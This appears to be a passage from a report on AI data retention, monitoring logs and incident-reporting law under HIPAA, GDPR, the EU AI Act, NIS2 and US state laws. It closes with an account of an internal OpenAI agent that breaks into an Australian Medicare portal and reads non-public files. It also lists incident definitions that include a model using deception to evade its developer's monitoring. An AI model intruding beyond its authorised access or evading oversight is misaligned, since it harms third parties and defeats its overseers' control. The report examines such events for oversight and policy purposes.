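| OpenAI: its own service | Monitoring logs, up to 30 days or longer if needed for law or safety | Automated systems and staff | Zero retention on approval, now also with storage the customer controls |
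| Amazon: Fable | All traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems and Amazon staff | The same Anthropic programme, through Amazon |
| Amazon: OpenAI's main models | Flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | Automated systems | Zero retention on request |
| Google: Fable, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol | All traffic, up to 30 days | Automated tools; Google staff for flagged prompts | Zero retention if the model's developer approves |
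| Google: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Google may log traffic for up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Automated systems; staff only for some customers' flagged prompts | A negotiated master agreement excludes human review |
| Microsoft: OpenAI's models | A sample of traffic after signs of abuse | Automated systems, then Microsoft staff | Approval for modified monitoring, which ends storage and human review |

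Anthropic and OpenAI differ less on retention than their announcements suggest. OpenAI can, after written notice, withdraw a customer's zero retention for a particular model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag. The main difference is that Anthropic began with a rule for everyone and added exceptions, while OpenAI offers exceptions to approved customers and can withdraw them individually.

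Zero retention also has exceptions. At OpenAI, it excludes several functions that agents commonly use, such as stored files and saved conversations, which keep data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse, regardless of the contract, because it has to report such material.

A data retention approval from one host does not apply on another. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* states that approval from OpenAI does not cover the same models on Google's platform, which stores prompts and responses in the United States by default. In its terms for Fable 5, Google still tells customers to enable sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic states that the data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools read the data there, but a hospital's contract should specify where the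 data is stored and who can read it.

European customers have had particular trouble with Claude on Microsoft's platform. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, not Microsoft, was the data processor, and that customers could not confine processing to Europe. It quoted a forum post by an anonymous consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, barred Claude on the platform for this reason. A single post is little evidence of how many banks did the same.

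### Two records with different readers

An operator's log and the developer's copy of prompts and outputs serve different purposes, so the operator can't rely on the developer's copy to spare it the cost of keeping a log, or on its own log to satisfy the developer.

| | Developer's record | Operator's log |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect misuse of the model | Establish what the agent did and who approved it |
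| Content | Prompts and outputs, compared across sessions and accounts | Also tool calls, permissions, edits, signatures and effects |
| Duration | Usually 30 days, longer if flagged | As long as the operator may have to account for an event |
| Readers | Automated systems; a few reviewers at the developer or host | Engineers, auditors, investigators and regulators |

If a regulator asks in December about a switching list from September, the developer will no longer have its copy. Conversely, a thief might copy the electricity company's access key and use it from another country to look for flaws in a bank's software. Those requests wouldn't pass through the company's agent or appear in its log, so only the developer or host could see them.

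With zero retention, an operator cannot check its own log against the developer's copy. Storing logs in the customer's cloud account makes that check less reliable, because the same administrators may control both copies.

### A US hospital and its supplier

Suppose a hospital wants Fable to summarise patients' records before discharge. HIPAA, the main US federal privacy law for health records, treats a supplier that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital as a "business associate", and the two must sign an agreement before the supplier receives any data. The supplier must protect the data, use it only as the agreement and the law allow, report breaches, and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the data where feasible. Federal guidance applies these duties even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and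 has no key, so a hospital that holds its own keys still needs an agreement.

HIPAA does not prohibit 30-day retention. An agreement may let a supplier use patient data for its own "proper management and administration", and a developer would probably argue that this includes detecting misuse. The hospital's difficulty is more likely to lie in its settings. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists which combinations its agreement covers:

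| Way of using Claude | Covered by the agreement? | Can it use Fable? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA-ready programming interface, standard retention | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary programming interface, zero retention | Yes | No |
| Ordinary programming interface, standard retention | No | Yes |

A hospital programmer working under the second arrangement gets an error when requesting Fable. Turning on retention fixes the error but takes the workspace outside the hospital's agreement with Anthropic, so sending another patient record there would probably breach HIPAA. The hospital should block that setting centrally. If it buys Claude through a cloud host, Anthropic's agreement does not apply, and the hospital needs one with the host.

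### European law and the request to erase

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital in Dublin would have to collect personal data for specified purposes, avoid using it for incompatible ones, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require. The regulation doesn't set a fixed retention period. Keeping data for thirty days to detect misuse is easier to defend than keeping it indefinitely, and keeping flagged content for two years would need its own justification.

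It is harder to determine whose purpose misuse detection serves. A developer that acts only on the hospital's documented instructions is a "processor". If the developer decides why it keeps the data, it is a "controller" and needs its own legal basis. Companies often rely on their "legitimate interests" for security monitoring, but health data also requires a condition from a stricter list that does not include legitimate interests. The hospital could instruct the developer to monitor for misuse, which would help keep the developer a processor, but this argument is weaker if the developer refuses service to customers who won't give that instruction.

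Suppose a patient asks the hospital to erase everything it holds about the summary. The right to erasure does not apply to data that EU or national law requires the hospital to keep. If the EU AI Act requires the hospital to keep a high-risk system's logs for a minimum period, it can refuse to erase those logs until the period ends, after which it needs another reason to keep them. The exception does not cover a copy of the prompt that a programmer saved for debugging, or data kept only because of a US court order or a developer's own policy.

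The hospital can reduce the conflict by logging less. An entry can refer to version 3 of a patient's note without reproducing it, provided the records system keeps that version. If the log has to contain the text, the hospital can encrypt each patient's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to erase them. The fingerprints in a hash chain still match because the encrypted entries have not changed. The law is less settled on whether destroying a key always counts as erasure.

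### What redaction, encryption and local review give up

Redaction removes identifying details before the prompt leaves the hospital. HIPAA lists 18 kinds of identifier to take out, including most dates more exact than a year. A summary of a hospital stay still has to put events in order, so the hospital could replace dates with "day 1" and "day 2". Redaction software also misses some identifiers. If each note contains 20 identifiers and the software independently catches each one 99% of the time, about 18% of notes (1 − 0.99²⁰) would still contain at least one. Redaction is worth doing as a second protection, but the hospital shouldn't treat redacted prompts as anonymous.

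Encryption protects stored data from a thief, and a customer that holds the key can cut off access. Encryption does not hide the prompt from the model, which has to read it, or from the monitoring software. A customer's key also protects only the copies encrypted with it. Google, for example, does not encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with customers' keys, so those logs would stay readable after a bank revoked its key.

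OpenAI's Private Safety Processing goes further. Automated systems examine related requests, while the customer either stores the content or holds the keys to it. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Its staff cannot read the content even then, so they cannot easily recognise a false alarm. A hospital that OpenAI wrongly restricts may have to prove the mistake by handing over the prompts it wanted to keep private.

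Anthropic's programme sends the warnings to the customer. Banks and hospitals asked for this because rules limit who may see confidential dealings or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have clearance. In Anthropic's launch announcement, Wells Fargo welcomed keeping its logs under its own keys while Anthropic runs the detection, though such announcements leave out customers who remained unconvinced.

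Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that local review also means customers must now staff the alert queue. If a bank makes 200,000 requests a day and the system flags one in 2,000, its analysts receive 100 alerts. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours of work a day. A large bank can staff this, but a rural hospital may have nobody to read a warning at night, when a thief is most likely to use a stolen login.

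When each company stores its own traffic, the developer also sees less. An attacker who uses stolen accounts at five companies leaves only part of the pattern in each company's storage, and Anthropic would have to combine signals from all five to see the whole. The person who receives a warning may also be the one who caused it, so alerts should go to someone outside the team that runs the model, as with alarms about a log that stops receiving entries. For the same reason, that team should not be able to delete the stored traffic before the 30 days are up.

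## What the law requires on logs and incident reports

Developers set their 30-day limits by contract. Laws can also require an operator to keep its own logs for months or years, and to report an accident within as little as an hour. Legislators wrote most of these laws without AI in mind. The EU AI Act is the main exception, but its logging duties for infrastructure start only in December 2027. Until then, a European electricity company follows general network security rules. An American one follows grid reliability standards. Both sets of rules apply whether or not an AI system drafted the switching list.

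### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system's intended use decides whether it is one. Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. AI doesn't become high-risk merely because a power company uses it. (Hospitals and banks mostly come under other parts of the Act, which cover medical devices, the triage of emergency patients and credit scoring.)

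*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, changes the definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, automation or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

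The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples that accompanies its draft guidelines, sorts some typical uses:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load; managing fault tickets |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
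| Water and gas | Sensing pressure in a drinking-water system | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Electricity | Finding anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control centre of a likely outage |

A purely advisory tool often falls outside the high-risk category. The Commission excludes the outage warning because it is one precaution among several and only adds to the control centre's options. But the electricity examples are hard to apply, because another excluded system also finds anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, and the same product could fit both descriptions. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines explain that human involvement does not rule out high-risk status, because that status depends on the system's intended purpose.

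The switching agent is a borderline case. It drafts text, has no connection to the switches, and works under an engineer who signs every list. But a crew uses the list to see where to earth a line, and a missing earthing point can kill someone. The case for including the agent seems stronger, since the amended Act counts a component whose failure would endanger people even if its maker calls it an assistant. The agent's provider could still claim an exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but it would have to document its reasoning and register the system.

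The provider in this sense is whoever develops the agent, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. That could be an integrator or the electricity company, which would then be both provider and deployer. The frontier developer supplies only the model. Once the high-risk duties apply, the frontier developer and the agent's provider will have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An operator can use this rule to ask for notice of model changes, or for a record of which model answered each request.

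### Automatic logs, kept for six months

*Article 12*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records are meant to help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, support monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor how the system operates.

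Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Someone investigating a switching accident would want much the same information, especially who verified the result, but the Act doesn't expressly require the agent's log to name the engineer who changed step 7. The provider has to work out which events are relevant. The draft standards help, but they also leave much to the provider's judgement.

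Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is too short for the switching agent's logs, because a wrongly labelled switch may cause no trouble until a crew next works on that line, perhaps two years later.

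Both duties cover only the logs a company controls. If the integrator holds the tool calls and the electricity company holds the signatures, each must keep its own records, but neither has to combine them. An authority can obtain the provider's logs through a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with its investigation. The electricity company should therefore require copies of the integrator's records in its contract, with identifiers that let an investigator match the two sets.

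### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The logging rules apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The original start dates were 2 August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed both in an amending regulation published nine days before the first date.

Legislators gave two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would have had to guess what compliance required, which would have raised their costs, and they might have received different answers in different countries.

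Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Following one is voluntary, but a company that takes another route has to justify it. The European logging standard should appear in May 2027, about seven months before the new deadline. The Commission's original proposal for the delay, in November 2025, tied the start of the obligations to the availability of standards, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The final text fixes the dates, which makes planning easier, but companies may have to comply without the standards if they are delayed again.

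In a joint opinion in January, the EU's data protection authorities objected to delaying the core duties while AI was changing so quickly, and asked legislators to keep the original dates for some of them. Their objection is especially strong for logging, because a provider can record a time, a model version and a signature without a standard, even if it may well need one to know how accurate a system has to be.

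Systems already in use gain much more than 16 months. The regulation exempts a high-risk system that entered service before the new date, until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully on the market before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. If the electricity company brought its agent into the control room in October 2026, the agent could stay outside the logging rules indefinitely. Replacing the model that writes the lists would probably count as a significant change, so the exemption gives the company a reason to keep an old model. The company may not be able to keep it for long, since developers retire old versions.

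The delay covers the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties on them. It does not cover Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, which is in another chapter and has formally applied since August 2026. But it is hard to report an accident with a high-risk system while the rules that define one are suspended, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect on infrastructure before December 2027.

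### Rules that already apply

Several older laws require logs whether or not a system contains AI. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has covered banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. The NIS2 directive, which each member country applies through its own law, covers network security in energy, health care, water, transport and other essential sectors. In the United States, HIPAA applies to health records, the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) apply to the grid, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets rules for brokers' records.

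| Rule | Events covered | Retention period | Outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Events relevant to risk, monitoring after sale and operation | At least six months | National market surveillance authority |
| DORA | Access, changes, capacity, system operations and network traffic | Set by the firm according to risk | Financial supervisor |
| NIS2 | Security events, as national law and the company's own risk measures require | No common period for electricity companies | National cybersecurity authority |
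| HIPAA | Activity in systems that hold electronic patient data | Six years for required documentation; none stated for raw logs | Department of Health and Human Services |
| NERC CIP-007 | Logins, failed access attempts and malicious code on important grid control systems | At least 90 days for the logs | NERC, its regional bodies and the federal energy regulator |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' business records and communications | Three or six years for most records | The SEC and the brokers' self-regulatory body |

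These laws rarely require the record that would explain an agent's mistake. A log that met CIP-007 would show that someone logged in to a control system at 14:02, but it would not contain the draft list. CIP-007 and CIP-010 probably don't cover the agent's office network anyway.

HIPAA requires a hospital to record and examine activity in its systems. The hospital must also keep, for six years, its security policies and its records of any actions that HIPAA requires it to document. Many hospitals keep every log for six years, which is prudent, but HIPAA doesn't clearly require it.

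The securities rule comes closest to covering what an AI agent writes, because it applies to records regardless of what software wrote them. If a broker's AI agent emails a client about a trade, the broker generally has to keep that email for three years. Since 2023, brokers have been able to use either write-once storage or a system with an audit trail that can recreate the original if someone changes or deletes it.

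Reporting deadlines vary even more than retention periods. Under DORA, a bank must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A hospital in the United States must notify the people affected by a breach of patient data within 60 days of discovering it. A grid operator must report a successful attack on its important control systems within an hour of determining that it is reportable. That rule covers malicious or suspicious events, so an agent's accidental error would not trigger it, though separate rules cover large outages.

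### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places binding duties on AI in infrastructure. The Act defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport and loan decisions. Businesses that provide such systems must manage risks, be able to explain the systems' results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep documents that show what they did.

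Those documents differ from an automatic log because they could show that a supplier had planned for an engineer to check every list, but not whether the engineer did so on 7 March. The duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so an electricity company that only uses a purchased agent might not have them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large supplier could treat as a minor expense, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Korea's duties are already in force, though, unlike the EU's.

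### From a log entry to a report

An authority normally receives a report from the company rather than its raw logs, though it may ask for the logs later. Someone at the company first has to notice the harm and connect it to the agent, usually by tracing the switch operation back to a signed list and a session number. The company then decides which laws apply, reports what it knows, and corrects the account as it learns more.

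Most deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, which can be long before it knows the cause. The European Commission's *Article 73* therefore allows an incomplete first report. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is reduced to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

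The company also has to preserve evidence. It should suspend routine deletion, copy the logs and settings, and ask the model's developer to keep its copy of the traffic before the 30 days run out. Under Article 73, the provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An integrator that wants to fix the agent quickly should first save the faulty version.

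The European Commission had to issue guidance on these requirements by 2 August 2025. Its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), announced a draft and a reporting template on 26 September, eight weeks late.

### One outage under two European laws

The outage that cut off 900 homes would probably be too small to report under either the AI Act or NIS2. Suppose instead that the company replaces its agent's model in January 2028 and the change brings the agent under the AI Act. At 08:35 on Tuesday 7 March, a switch operator follows a signed list and opens the wrong switch. The overload destroys a large transformer, and 60,000 homes lose power until evening. By noon an engineer has found the wrong switch number in the agent's draft.

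Counting from 08:35, and setting aside the rule on overlapping reports for now, the deadlines would be:

| Deadline | Duty | What the log has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | AI Act: the company tells the agent's provider, then the authority | Session, agent version and model version |
| Wednesday 8 March, 08:35 | NIS2: early warning | Any sign that an attacker was involved |
| Thursday 9 March | AI Act: report, if the disruption was serious and irreversible | Evidence that the agent probably contributed |
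| Friday 10 March, 08:35 | NIS2: fuller notification | Sequence of events, severity and any traces of an attack |
| Friday 17 March | AI Act: report, if somebody died | Link between the list and the death |
| Wednesday 22 March | AI Act: report of other serious harm, such as the loss of the transformer | Link between the list and the damage |
| Monday 10 April | NIS2: final report, a month after the notification | Root cause and repairs |

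The early warning must state whether the company suspects a malicious act. An engineer can't judge this from the final list alone, but a log of every document the agent read would let the company search for planted instructions that same day.

The AI Act's two-day reporting limit may seldom apply to blackouts. Springlex's annotated version of the Act, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, includes the definition, which requires the disruption to be both serious and irreversible, and power nearly always comes back. If "irreversible" refers to the supply, a blackout of a whole city might not count, and the company would have to judge the incident by any injuries or ruined transformers instead. An authority could reasonably read the term more broadly, to include equipment that takes a year to replace.

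NIS2 covers mistakes as well as attacks, but it defines an incident by its effect on data or on services offered through network and information systems, so a lawyer might argue that opening the wrong switch by hand does not count. It would be safer for the company to send the early warning anyway, since an unnecessary warning does much less harm than a missing one. A separate EU directive on critical entities also requires a first notice within 24 hours when there is a major disruption to essential services, whatever the cause.

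Article 73 limits duplicate reports. If the provider of a listed high-risk system is subject to other EU reporting duties "equivalent" to the AI Act's, the only incidents it must report under the AI Act are infringements of fundamental rights. The outcome in the example therefore depends on who built the agent. If the electricity company built it, the company is the provider and is subject to NIS2. The provider's reports on 9, 17 and 22 March would then not be required, provided that NIS2 counts as equivalent. If an integrator outside NIS2 built the agent, the integrator must still report under the AI Act, while the electricity company reports under NIS2. It is also unclear whether the exemption relieves the company of its separate duty as a deployer to inform the market authority.

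Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance covers how Article 73 interacts with other reporting laws. Reducing duplicate reports makes sense during a blackout. But the NIS2 report goes to a cybersecurity authority, while the power to order a faulty product off the market lies with the market surveillance authority. Unless the cybersecurity authority passes the report on, other utilities could keep using the same agent.

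### Developers' deadlines in California and New York

California and New York both put the reporting duty on the developer of the frontier model. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement of the law, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

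New York's limit is a fifth of California's, but the definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. California's has four parts:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

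The New York legislature first passed a broader definition of an incident in June 2025. It included a model acting on its own without a user asking it to, the escape of a model's weights, and a critical failure of its controls. These events counted even if nobody had been hurt, provided they were evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended Act largely follows California's wording.

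A narrow definition makes it clear to developers what they have to report, spares them from learning two sets of terms, and keeps a small state office from being overwhelmed by reports of minor faults. But the broader definition would have captured near misses, which are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for that reason. If developers have to report only after an injury or proof of deception, they can legally say nothing about a model that breaks into a hospital's computers without damaging anything, even though operators would want to hear about it.

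### The breach of the Medicare portal

Such an event had already happened in Australia at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, failed, and then turned to the Medicare portal, which Services Australia runs. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

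OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. It wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or patients' records, or had deleted anything. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

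The 83 days between the breach and the email divide into 54 before OpenAI's internal record and 29 after it. Reporting deadlines usually start with discovery, so they could have shortened only the second period. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the main laws compare as follows:

| Duty | Latest date for notice | Who would have heard | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: 15 days | 27 August | California's emergency office | Probably not, since nobody was hurt |
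| RAISE Act: 72 hours | 15 August | New York State | Not yet in force, with the same difficulty over the definition |
| AI Act, Article 55: "without undue delay" | No fixed date | The EU's AI Office | Doubtful, for an internal model and an Australian victim |
| NIS2, if Australia had such a law: 24 hours | 12 September | The victim's own cybersecurity authority | No, and the victim's deadline would have started only when its staff saw the email on 11 September |

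According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, and the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance should make companies more willing to report. But the duty applies only when a model causes or contributes to a serious incident, and reading part of a statistics server's files in Canberra would be hard to fit under the Act's definition.

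Australia's own laws would not have helped much either. The reporting rules for critical infrastructure apply to the organisation that runs the asset, and Services Australia could not report a break-in it didn't know about. Privacy law requires notice of breaches that expose personal information and are likely to cause serious harm. If OpenAI's account of what the agent read is right, serious harm was not likely.

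None of these duties would clearly have brought Australia earlier notice. A rule requiring the developer to tell the victim within 72 hours of discovery would have given notice by 15 August, 26 days before the email. The rule would have to cover internal models and break-ins that cause no injury. A developer can't always identify the victim or confirm the breach within three days, but allowing an incomplete first report followed by a full one, as the AI Act does, would solve most of that problem.

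The first 54 days of the delay were a monitoring problem. OpenAI found the June breach only in a retrospective review, which was possible because it still had records of the runs. Under a 30-day deletion rule, the evidence would have been gone on 19 July. To shorten the 54 days, a law would have to require developers to check their agents' outside connections promptly, or start the reporting deadline when a reasonable check would have found the breach.

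OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 in the morning. Services Australia's security team first saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and began validating it after the weekend. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A faster legal deadline would have done less to speed up the response if the notice had still gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which could require developers to send urgent notices to a national contact point staffed around the clock.
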